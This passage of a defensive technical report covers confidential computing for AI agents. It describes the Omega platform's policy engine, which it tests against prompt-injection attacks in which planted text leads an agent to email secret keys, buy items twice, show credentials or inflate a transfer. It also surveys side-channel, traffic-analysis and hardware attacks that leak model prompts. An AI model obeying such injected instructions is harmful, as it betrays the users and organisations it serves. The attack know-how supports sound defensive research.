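Omega can also put an agent's measurements in its messages to other agents. Forough and colleagues consider this one of the more complete published models for proving an agent's identity to its collaborators. When the bank's agent and the search firm's agent run in the same CVM, the chain of attestations is simpler because one platform has measured both. If the search agent then delegates to a court-records agent in another data centre, the bank still has the chain problem for that step.

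### What the formal proof covers

The designers checked the attestation protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol and can prove that none exist. The attacker in their model can read, change and drop any message on the network. The model allows any number of users and sessions and includes participants whose secrets have leaked to the attacker.

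The Tamarin prover verified two properties in about 200 seconds. First, if a user accepts the platform's evidence, a genuine Omega instance with the stated configuration holds the other end of the encrypted channel, and the attacker does not know the key. Second, if the user later accepts the evidence attached to an answer, such an instance computed that answer for the user's request, using the agent, model, adapters and policy it specified, and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the answer.

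Both results assume that CVM and GPU attestation works correctly and that Omega's connection to the registry is secure. The model also treats the cryptography as unbreakable, as is usual in such proofs. It does not cover availability, since an attacker who can drop every message can always stop the service.

The proof models platform attestation and agent execution separately, so it does not directly cover the two phases working together. It also covers only the protocol, so a mistake in Omega's Python implementation could break either property even though the proof holds.

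As with any attestation, valid evidence from Omega does not show that the agent's answer is good advice. Omega lists model attestation as its protection against backdoors in models, but this only prevents someone from substituting a different model. It does not protect against a backdoor inserted by the model's own developer.

### Rules for tool calls and messages

Omega restricts an agent's behavior with a policy engine, which runs in the orchestrator, outside the agents' sandboxes. The engine checks every MCP tool call and every A2A message to another agent. It blocks any call the policy does not allow and sends the agent an error. The agent cannot read or change the policy.

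Developers write policies with blanks, and users fill them in when they send a request. A compiler turns the completed policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine.

One of the designers' examples is a shopping agent. A user asks for a guitar, but malicious text tells the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule that permits one purchase from a listed shop looks roughly like this:

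allow :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, allowed_shops) ∧ functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)

The call must use the tool "buy_item" on a server from the user's list. There can be at most one call to that tool, including the current one. Suppose the list contains only Guitar Shop.

| The agent's call | Is the server listed? | Is it the permitted tool? | Purchases, counting this one | Result |
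|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a guitar from Guitar Shop | Yes | Yes | 1 | Allowed |
| Buy another guitar from Guitar Shop | Yes | Yes | 2 | Blocked |
| Buy a guitar from an unlisted shop | No | Yes | Not relevant | Blocked |
| Show the user's password | Yes | No | Not relevant | Blocked |

The rule only counts calls, so if the shop's tool accepts a quantity, the malicious text could make the agent order two guitars in a single call. The rule would also allow one guitar at ten times the normal price. Omega's language can limit a call's arguments as well, so the developer could close both gaps, but only if they anticipated them. If the developer mistyped the tool's name inside the count, the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply.

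The bank could write its permission table for transfer 4470 in such rules. The rules could not require, as RTBAS does, that no outside text influenced the decision, because Omega's conditions describe only the call and not the material that led to it. They also do not cover the agent's answers to the user, which is the route EchoLeak used.

Omega keeps a tamper-evident log of the agents' actions and the engine's decisions, and it returns the relevant entries with each answer. After a wrong payment, the bank could see from the log which agent requested it and that the policy allowed it.

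### Five attacks and five matching policies

The designers tested the engine with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a security benchmark for MCP. They wrote the attacks and mock tools themselves. The tools reported whether the agent had misused them. The attacks fell into five groups, each with 20 user requests and a malicious instruction in the model's context. The agent used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the results are averages of ten runs.

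| Attack | Example of the malicious instruction | Policy | Success without Omega | Success with Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email a file of secret keys to a stranger | List the permitted recipients | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated tool use | Buy guitars in pairs | Allow one purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Read a prohibited file first | List the permitted files | 100% | 0% |
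| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | Leave that tool out of the policy | 99.5% | 0% |
| Disrupted task | Add 1,000 to a money transfer | Ask the user to approve the transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros show that the engine applies its rules correctly. They are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, because the designers wrote each policy against an attack they already knew. The last zero also depends on the user noticing that a $125 transfer has become $1,125. A rule that fixed the amount in advance would be safer.

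The tests excluded tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The designers say Omega prevents this by attesting the tools. Attestation should catch a description that changes after approval, but it would not catch one that was already malicious when the bank approved it.

An agent can still fail to complete its task when Omega blocks a harmful call. GPT-OSS-120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without malicious text. This fell to 71.2% with malicious text and recovered only to 81% with Omega's policies. The policies helped because the model could try something else after receiving an error message. A smaller DeepSeek model fell from 76% to 18.3% and recovered only to 27.3%. A launderer who could not make the agent release money might still be able to keep it from doing its job.

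The designers did not test the policies on requests without malicious text, so the results do not show how often the policies block legitimate work. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, compared with the 1.67 seconds the model needed for a typical request.

### Omega's speed

Omega's main performance tests used tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use realistic websites for jobs such as shopping and managing accounts. The tests left out two of WebArena's six sites because of technical problems. The agents used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The tests compared Omega with three set-ups that gave each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or CVM. All four set-ups used one shared model service, and only the CVM set-up and Omega used the GPU's confidential mode.

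| Set-up | Time to start an agent | Time to first token | Omega's latency per turn in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | About 0.03 seconds | 20.38 ms | 36% higher |
| Virtual machines | About 6.5 seconds | 22.67 ms | 7% higher |
| CVMs | About 18 seconds | 31.78 ms | 5–20% lower |
| Omega | About 0.1 seconds | 31.33 ms | – |

Omega starts agents quickly because its CVM is already running. Latency per turn is the total time for a task, including agent startup, divided by the number of turns, so Omega compares better with virtual machines and CVMs on short tasks than on long ones. An agent that ran all day would gain much less from the fast start. Omega's results also exclude the time for measuring components.

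Most of the delay before the first token comes from the confidential GPU. The inference step took 28.67 milliseconds in Omega and 15.38 with containers. Omega was slightly slower than the CVM set-up at this step but returned the result faster through shared memory. Throughput differed by less than 3% between the virtual machines and the two confidential set-ups.

Shared memory also made messages between agents three to seven times faster than the HTTP connections in the other set-ups. When several agents passed a message along a chain, Omega was up to 7.4 times as fast as separate CVMs, though this advantage applies only within one machine.

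Omega used about a tenth as much memory as separate CVMs and 1.54 gibibytes more than containers. The test used idle Python programs as agents, and the saving would be smaller for agents that use a lot of memory themselves.

To estimate performance at a larger scale, the designers simulated 64 servers and 10,000 agents, using 12 hours of request times from Microsoft's cloud. The 99th-percentile delay before an agent could start was about 20 times shorter with Omega than with CVMs. Microsoft's data did not include agents, so the designers assigned requests to them at random. If a few agents received most of the requests, each request would be more likely to reach an agent that was already running, and slow starts would matter less.

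### What the prototype lacks

None of these measurements used the three privilege levels, because the prototype did not implement the isolation based on them. The designers also switched off measured boot for the tests, which ran a set of agents together on Linux inside a CVM with a confidential GPU. The CVM still protected the agents from the host, but only ordinary software separated them from the platform.

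The designers estimated the missing cost from a small separate test. A round trip between privilege levels took 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds. Agents called Omega three times at the start and twice in each turn, and each call needs two switches. The longest tasks had 31 turns, which gives

(3 + 2 × 31) × 2 × 0.01 ms ≈ 1.3 ms

for the whole task. The designers put the overhead at 0.005 to 0.03% of the total time. This is a reasonable estimate for the calls themselves, but it does not include the cost of setting permissions for each page or of other work that might require a switch. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would not exceed 3%.

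The lack of a security test is more serious than the uncertain overhead. The designers did not show that a sandbox stops a malicious agent from reaching the platform or the trusted monitor. Hacher is some evidence that the missing part is feasible, because it uses the same AMD privilege levels and can call a running trustlet in under 10.3 milliseconds. But Hacher runs short cloud functions, not agents that share a GPU.

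Omega's threat model also excludes side-channel and physical attacks, as does SEV-SNP's, according to Asad and colleagues. Excluding side channels is harder to justify when agents from different owners share a CVM, because they also share its processors and model service.

Because all the agents run in one CVM, they also fail together. A platform crash would stop both the bank's agent and the search firm's agent, and an attacker who took over the platform could read both agents' data.

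*AgenTEE* (2026), a separate, later system for phones and other edge devices, isolates the components more strictly than Omega does. It puts the agent's software, the model and outside applications in separate Arm CCA realms, which attest one another and communicate only through explicit channels. The hardware therefore enforces the boundaries that Omega partly leaves to its platform. *AgenTEE* reports less than 5.15% overhead compared with running the same components without this protection. This approach suits a device with a few agents, but a cloud company with thousands would again have to pay for many separate confidential machines.

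## What still leaks from a working trusted execution environment

Intel's threat model for TDX, like Omega's, excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory-access patterns or network traffic. Even if every chip works as specified, the cloud administrator still manages a CVM's memory, decides when it runs, and carries all its network traffic. The administrator's programs can also share the CVM's caches. This access may be enough to recover much of what the compliance agent reads and follow its work without decrypting anything.

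### How addresses can spell out a text

A tokenizer turns text into token numbers by looking up each piece of the text in a table. Imagine a model that knows only four tokens, each on its own page of memory:

| Token | Page |
|---|---|
| freeze | 1 |
| release | 2 |
| transfer | 3 |
| account | 4 |

When the agent reads "release transfer", the tokenizer accesses page 2 and then page 3. Both pages are encrypted, but the hypervisor can find out which page the CVM accesses next. An administrator who knows the tokenizer's memory layout can therefore work out the text from the order of the page numbers, which stronger encryption would not hide.

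In llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.2 occupy 2,175 memory pages, or about 59 tokens per page. If all tokens were equally likely, identifying one would take log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and the page number would reveal log₂ 2,175 ≈ 11 of them. The processor's cache can reveal most of the rest because it handles memory in lines of only 64 bytes.

*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, combined page and cache observations to attack Intel TDX. A malicious hypervisor observed small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on a Xeon 6 as they processed 500 questions, with one observation per question. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, and the attack recovered more than half of the questions perfectly. It also recovered complete credit card details from made-up customer profiles in 79.2% of cases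 with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

These tests ran the whole model on the CPU. A confidential GPU would not have prevented the leak, because servers normally tokenize text on the CPU first. An attacker controlling the hypervisor first had to find where the tokens were, which took about six hours and thousands of prompts of the attacker's choosing. The attacker could submit such prompts by emailing an agent that reads mail from outsiders, though a bank running the agent might notice thousands of strange emails.

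According to Intel's April 2026 security announcement, *TDXRay*, the attack uses "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources, and software inside the TEE can mitigate it. The bank, or whoever wrote its model server, therefore has to fix the leak.

### Oblivious lookups and OTRO

Oblivious RAM, which Opal uses for an agent's long-term memory, makes the addresses independent of the text. In a simple version, the software adds three dummy entries to the four-token table and shuffles all seven into a secret order. It keeps a copy of each entry it reads in a small protected *stash*. If it needs the same entry again, it takes the copy from the stash and reads an unused dummy from the table to hide the repetition.

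| Token needed | Position read in the ordinary table | Position read in the oblivious table |
|---|---|---|
| release | 2 | 5 |
| transfer | 3 | 1 |
| release | 2 | 7 (a dummy) |

The administrator sees positions 5, 1 and 7. Any other three-token text would also have produced three different positions in random order.

This is slow because the software must scan the whole stash at every lookup, since stopping early would leak information. After three lookups it may have no dummies left, so it must reshuffle the whole table using steps that don't reveal the new order. The reshuffling work grows as N log² N for a table of N entries, and a real tokenizer has hundreds of thousands.

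Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, measured these slowdowns on an Intel TDX machine with an H100 GPU. The simple version made the tokenizer 114 times slower, or 3.6 times slower without the reshuffling. A common alternative arranges the entries in a tree and reads a whole path through it for each lookup. This avoids the large reshuffles but made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, and the first token of the answer took 3.1 times as long on average.

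Because a tokenizer's tables never change while the server is running, OTRO, a design from June, can keep a pool of 26 to 40 copies of them, each in a different secret order. One copy answers lookups while OTRO reshuffles used-up copies in the background. OTRO also cuts long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory.

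| Test | Change in time to first token |
|---|---|
| 2,000-word prompts, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters | 1.8 to 2.1 times as long |
| 100,000-word prompts, same models | 2.4 to 4.1% shorter |
| Prompts above 16,000 words, Gemma with 4 billion parameters | 1.4 to 1.9 times as long |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, busy server, slowest 1% of requests | 3.3 to 4.4% longer |
| The same, lighter load | 13 to 28% longer |

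The speed-up for very long prompts comes from overlapping CPU and GPU work, which the unprotected server did not do. The small Gemma model did worse because the GPU processed its prompts faster than the copies could reshuffle. A bank with a single compliance agent would probably see results closer to the light-load figures, although the agent's long histories would help hide the delay.

OTRO does not conceal the length of a prompt, which an attacker with a list of candidate prompts can use to narrow the list. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real prompts, so identifying one required log₂ 20,000 = 14.29 bits of information. The length alone supplied 8.75 bits, leaving 5.54, or about 47 candidates. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, it left only about two. Also knowing the number of table lookups would have reduced the 47 candidates to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the lookup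 count up. The administrator has no such list for a new case file, but might have one if the agent fills in standard letters.

### Leakage from skipped weights

Protecting the tokenizer is not enough if the model's memory accesses depend on the text. An ordinary model reads all its weights for every token, so the access pattern is always the same. In some models, however, most neurons output zero for any given token, and serving programs such as PowerInfer save time by skipping the weights that would only multiply those zeros. In a model with four neurons, "freeze" might use the weights of neurons 1 and 3, and "release" those of neurons 2 and 3, so an attacker who sees which weights are read could tell the two words apart. Precomputing the noise in partial shielding similarly saves time but helps an attacker.

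*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, August 2026) demonstrated this leak on PowerInfer, running on the CPU inside an Intel TDX machine. The attacker controlled the host and had a copy of the model's weights, but could not prompt the model. Each neuron's weights filled more than one memory page, so page accesses showed whether the model had used that neuron. The attacker then searched for the token that produced the same pattern in the copy, trying the most likely next tokens first.

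An attacker who watched 100 neurons in the first layer could recover both prompts and answers from all five models tested. The recovered text had BLEU scores above 0.95, on a measure of overlap in short runs of words where 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2%, which a customer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. A private adapter did not protect the text, as four of the five models still gave scores above 0.98 when the attacker watched 200 neurons.

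When the attacker watched fewer neurons, some mistakes in the recovered text were hard to spot because the search favoured likely wording. In one example with 40 neurons, the attack recovered the year 1984 as 2001. A launderer who stole a case file this way could not fully trust its dates and amounts.

The attack works only if the server skips weights, and two of the five models do not naturally have enough zeros for that. For those two, Jo and colleagues changed PowerInfer to discard the weaker half of the neurons' outputs. A bank can stop the leak by turning off weight skipping, which may reduce the model's speed by up to half, or by running the whole model on a confidential GPU, where the host cannot observe memory accesses. Moving only the most active half of the neurons to the GPU is unreliable, since it reduced the score to 0.03 for one model but left three others at 1.

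### Leakage from the agent's answers

The agent's answers pass through a similar table in reverse. The model produces token numbers, and a *detokenizer* on the CPU looks up the text for each one. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detokenization Leaks*, in September, that these lookups also leak. They attacked ordinary laptops and desktops rather than a TEE, using a program without special privileges that shared a processor core with the model's software.

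This program could monitor only 64 sections of the cache, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly 2,000 tokens shared each section. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a second language model to turn the ambiguous observations into likely text. For complete answers, another model rated the reconstruction as having the same meaning as the original in 57 to 87% of general conversations and 60 to 93% of medical ones, depending on the computer, the software and the victim's model. On a live agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, the attack recovered the opening of an answer in 30% of cases, compared with 62% in a similar laboratory test.

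These percentages probably overstate the accuracy. The judge accepted one reconstruction in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi".

The study is therefore only indirect evidence about confidential computing. However, a malicious host has more control over the victim than this program had. Hornetz and colleagues expect that their attack on TDX could be adapted to target answers. OTRO also protects the detokenizer, adding less than 1% to the time between tokens.

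### What the agent's traffic reveals

Oblivious lookups protect only what happens in memory. The compliance agent also has to contact models, tools and other agents, and the cloud provider's network carries those messages. TLS hides their contents but not their destinations, sizes or times.

| What the administrator sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A connection to the payments system just after a transfer arrives | The agent has frozen the transfer |
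| A connection to the search firm | The agent is investigating someone |
| Far more model calls than usual | The case is long or difficult |
| A connection to the authority that receives reports of suspicious transfers | The bank has reported someone |

A launderer knows when his own transfers arrived, so he could use a list of connection times from a bribed administrator to work out which ones triggered an investigation. He could also send transfers of different sizes. If the agent contacts the search firm only after the larger ones, he can estimate the amount that triggers an investigation, even though the system prompt containing that amount stays encrypted.

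Different tools also produce different network traffic. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of the coding agent Claude Code. A web search produced mostly traffic to the model's provider, which ran the search. Fetching a web page added a lookup of the site's address and a download.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how well an observer could identify a whole task from only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets between agents and their model. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, medical reasoning and report writing.

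| What the observer used | Tasks identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Traffic of the whole team | 85–86% |
| The same traffic without any information about sizes | 54–59% |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5–78% |
| Traffic of a team organised differently from those in the training examples | 52% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The conditions favoured the observer, who had labelled examples of every kind of task and knew when each task began and ended. All the agents also used the same small model. But the observer did not know which computers were communicating, whereas a cloud administrator would know this.

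Li and colleagues obtained weaker results with a more varied set of agents. The best of 13 methods matched 72.7% of runs to the correct scenario out of five broad ones. Seven of the 13 missed more than half of the runs in which an agent acted maliciously, because many of these runs looked like normal work. An administrator may therefore find it easy to tell that the agent is working on a case but hard to tell what kind.

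The search firm's agent is more exposed because it visits many public websites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains. They recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts using only the addresses and times of those visits. For Marlin Trading, visits to a Cypriot company register and a court archive would reveal much of the question, even if the bank's own traffic revealed nothing.

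### The cost of hiding the traffic

Pouryousef and colleagues leave tests of most traffic defences to later work, but we can roughly estimate the overhead these defences would add for the compliance agent with simple arithmetic.

**Padding** makes messages the same size. If a typical message is 20 kilobytes and the longest is one megabyte, padding everything to a megabyte makes a typical message 50 times larger. Rounding each message up to the next power of two would at most double the traffic, but would still reveal each message's approximate size. Padding also leaves the timing visible, and timing and direction alone were enough to identify more than half of the tasks in the benchmark.

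**Batching** holds messages back and sends them at fixed times. It also helps with streamed answers, which otherwise leak information because packet size varies with token length (*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, 2025). But an agent usually needs one reply before it can make its next call, so if it can send only once a minute, a case with 12 calls in a row takes about 12 minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a transfer that is already frozen, but not for screening instant payments.

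**Cover traffic** consists of dummy messages that hide when the real ones are sent. If the agent needs the search firm twice a week but contacts it every hour, it sends 168 requests a week, or 84 for each real one. The dummies also have to look real from outside. An observer can pick them out if the search agent answers them immediately or visits no websites, so the bank may have to pay for many real searches it doesn't need.

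To limit the overhead, the bank could send cover traffic only to the search firm and the reporting authority, whose addresses reveal the most, and leave routine model calls uncovered. It could also run the search firm's agent in the same CVM as its own, as Omega allows. This would keep messages between the two agents off the network, but the search agent's visits to websites would remain visible.

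## Attacks that break the hardware protection

The hardware's guarantees depend on the chips working as specified, but researchers keep finding that they don't. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks on the kinds of CVM the bank could rent for its compliance agent.

A bribed cloud administrator could carry out some of these attacks remotely, with only control of the host's software. Others also require someone to open the server and attach a small circuit board to its memory.

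### Attacks through the host's software

A program's *stack pointer* holds the address of the memory where the program keeps local data and the place to return to after each subroutine. In January 2026, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that a malicious hypervisor can move this pointer inside an AMD CVM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* traces the problem to an internal configuration bit that the hypervisor should not have been able to set. An AMD core can run two threads at once, and setting the bit from one thread can corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM on the other, so that a program in the CVM uses the wrong data or jumps to the wrong code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker can then run commands inside the CVM with raised privileges, without decrypting its memory.

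AMD scores the flaw at 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. Zhang and colleagues told SecurityWeek that an attacker could steal keys and passwords and gain lasting control of the machine. The score is low partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges on the host, but that shouldn't reassure the bank, which is paying for confidential computing to protect it from attackers with those privileges.

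The next attack targets the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The table is stored in main memory, and AMD's security coprocessor fills it in at start-up. The coprocessor's writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes on this network, although AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) altered the firmware and the hypervisor so that the coprocessor's writes never reached the table. Start-up finished without an error, and the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there.

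An attacker who controls the table can switch on a CVM's debug mode after the customer has attested it, then read and change its memory. This took an average of 1.6 milliseconds in 1,006 trials. The attacker can also make a malicious machine's attestation report show an approved machine's measurement, which worked every time.

Two faults combined to make this possible. The coprocessor's firmware did not check that the routes were locked, and the network applied its device rules before its memory rules when handling the coprocessor's memory requests. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes only the missing check. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether correcting the routing itself would require a new generation of chips. AMD also counted no loss of confidentiality in its severity score of 5.9, even though the researchers could read a protected machine's memory.

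*Mior* (2026), another attack from ETH Zurich, uses a separate flaw to corrupt the same table by redirecting the coprocessor's writes to a device the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card because they believed the coprocessor reads its entries back, and the card could return them (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). The attack read and changed a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reached a similar result by making the coprocessor's view of memory differ from the main processor's.

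All three attacks work because the coprocessor relies on connections to memory that untrusted software helps to configure. AMD can block each attack as researchers report it, but the bank should expect more reports of this kind until AMD removes that dependence.

*SKYFALL*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in the same week of November as Mior, steals data without changing any. To speed up its cache, a processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where the data are. Two addresses can have the same hash, and a wrong guess can briefly expose data that the attacker has no right to read. The researchers recovered a CVM's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the test machine to pause while the key was in its registers, so a real attacker would need another way to find the right moment. For the compliance agent, such a key could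 decrypt years of stored case files.

These software attacks all target AMD, but this is weak evidence that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because they are proprietary and undocumented. However, they cite a Google Project Zero review that looked at malicious firmware on TDX and found no weakness. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November, among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD announced together.

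### Attacks on the memory modules

Memory encryption should make it pointless to tap the wires between a processor and its memory. On current server chips it falls short because it is *deterministic*. If k is the key, a the memory address and P the plaintext, the ciphertext is

C = E(k, a, P)

and the same three inputs always give the same C. Suppose the agent repeatedly writes a transfer's status to one address, and a technician with a probe sees the ciphertexts 7A, C3 and 7A. The technician knows that the first and last statuses are equal. If the transfer started out frozen, it is now frozen again.

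Cryptographic software leaks much more than this, because it often looks up prepared values in an order that depends on its secret key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered such keys from Intel and AMD machines by matching repeated ciphertexts, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. Earlier work had priced the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. AMD's newest chips can hide a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a probe on the wires.

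The encryption also does not guarantee *freshness*, so the processor can decrypt a value but cannot tell whether it is the latest one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a device that costs under $200, takes minutes to install, and makes the memory silently ignore selected writes. If the bank withdraws a branch manager's permission to release transfers and the memory ignores that write, the agent keeps reading the old permission. The effect resembles restoring an old disk, but a start-up check cannot catch it because it happens in live memory.

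On Intel TDX, the team used dropped writes to read a victim's memory, switch on its debug mode and forge its launch measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they demonstrated the memory read and the debug-mode switch only in TDX's default integrity mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

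Both physical attacks also require control of the server's software. The table compares them with the attacks that need only software.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Platforms | What is lost | Fix | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Integrity, and through it secrecy | Microcode since July 2025 | A flaw of low or medium severity |
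| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on Zen 5, patched on Zen 3 to 5 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware since November and December 2025 | A flaw of medium severity |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Coprocessor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | AMD is issuing fixes |
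| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | AMD is issuing fixes |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Host software and the memory bus | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy; attestation on Intel | None for existing chips | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Host software and the memory bus | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity; secrecy and attestation on TDX | No simple patch | Outside the threat model |

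The Hacker News reports that StackWarp affects Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors, but AMD lists the first two generations of EPYC as unaffected, probably because they predate SEV-SNP.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than leaked memory

An attacker who reads the memory of one confidential virtual machine (CVM) gets the secrets in that machine. Stealing the key used to attest that the machine is genuine lets the attacker create any number of fake CVMs, on any computer, and collect secrets created after the theft.

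An attacker who has the signing key can forge every part of the report Sign(M, H(N, K)). He copies the measurement M from the approved software, takes the nonce N from the verifier's request and uses a channel key K for which he holds the private key. The forged report passes all of the verifier's usual checks, since the nonce is fresh, the channel matches the report and the certificates lead back to Intel.

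Intel's SGX and TDX both get their attestation authority from one enclave that Intel signs. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's key from a machine that Intel's records showed as fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE.

Fabricked, Mior and DDRop forge attestation by changing the measurement on a genuine chip, which then signs a false report. These attacks are more limited than stealing a key because the attacker must keep control of a vulnerable server to continue forging reports, whereas a stolen key works long after the attacker has removed the probe.

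### The agent's credential, its peers and its GPU

Suppose the cloud administrator and a technician steal an attestation key from a server of the same type as the one running the compliance agent. With it, they run an ordinary program that impersonates the agent, and the bank's key server sends that program the payments credential and the key to the stored case files. Tying the credential to a private key inside the TEE does not help, because the fake agent can register its own key.

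The search firm's agent also accepts the false agent as the bank's and answers its questions about ongoing investigations. Any other agent that trusts this judgment makes the same mistake. An agent falsely posing as the search firm's could likewise collect the bank's token for reading a case file.

The payments system's own limits would still apply, because they do not depend on attestation. Checking the operator's signature on an agent's identity would also still expose the false agent, unless the thief could also collect the signing key.

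An attacker who can break CPU attestation can also get around GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran a language model chat service without TEE protection and presented a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not have to break the GPU, because a verifier that accepts a false CVM also accepts the GPU attestation it presents. The bank would then send its prompts to an unprotected machine, and the model's owner would release the key to the weights.

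### The dispute over physical access

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to an earlier attack. Intel and AMD also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

The vendors have a reasonable case for the exclusion. They published it in advance, and they designed these chips for data centres with guards, locks and cameras. Stronger protection also limits how much memory can be encrypted. The older SGX on personal computers had better protection but could encrypt at most 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. An attacker in a large cloud company would need both software control and time alone with the right server, and few employees have both.

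Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services that let anyone join with a home machine that passes attestation. The researchers broke the protection of BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, and showed that a dishonest operator could profit from its users' transactions without being noticed. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so occasional access to the machine would be enough.

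The exclusion is defensible as a specification, but it contradicts the common claim that a TEE protects data from the cloud provider. A TEE does not protect the bank from a provider that attacks its own customer, whether by choice or on a government's order. A bank may accept that risk when it rents from a large cloud company, but if it rents from an unknown owner on a decentralised network, it should assume that the owner can open the server's case.

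Vendors also partly choose what their threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another attack that needs physical access. AMD considers the attack out of scope but issued fixes anyway. Excluding physical attacks also does not rule out StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior or Skyfall, which need no physical access.

### Patches and minimum versions

An attestation report includes the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode, so a verifier can turn away machines without the latest fixes. For a standard EPYC 9005 chip, AMD's advisories on StackWarp and Fabricked lead to this rule, in which 0x marks a hexadecimal number:

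accept only if M = M_approved ∧ SNP firmware ≥ 0x5 ∧ microcode ≥ 0x51

The signature and nonce must also pass. This rule should stop the false reports from Fabricked, because the attack replaces the measurement but not the firmware version. The rule doesn't protect against a stolen Intel key, because anyone who holds the key can write any version into the report.

The bank can also raise the minimum version too early or too late. AMD released separate microcode for StackWarp in July 2025, but the complete firmware package for some servers followed only in December. A server maker has to build that package into its own update, and the cloud company has to install it. If the bank demands the new version before then, its agent cannot restart, but while the bank waits, the agent runs on a vulnerable machine. AMD added the minimum values for StackWarp to its advisory six weeks after publication,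 so customers who relied on it did not at first know what to demand.

A patch cannot recover anything already stolen. After a serious flaw, the bank would have to act in this order:

1. It stops its key server from releasing secrets to the affected versions.
2. It moves the agent to a patched machine, or to other hardware if no patch exists.
3. It replaces the payments credential and every token it has given to other agents.
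4. It encrypts the agent's memory again under a new key, and checks entries written during the exposed period.
5. It tells the search firm which attestation reports to distrust, so that the firm can do the same.

If the bank replaced the credential first, its key server might send the new one to the same vulnerable machine. Chuang and colleagues also show why agents should not share a secret. In the Secret blockchain network, which had a market value of about $57 million, every validating machine held the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network.

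### Revocation, custody and new hardware

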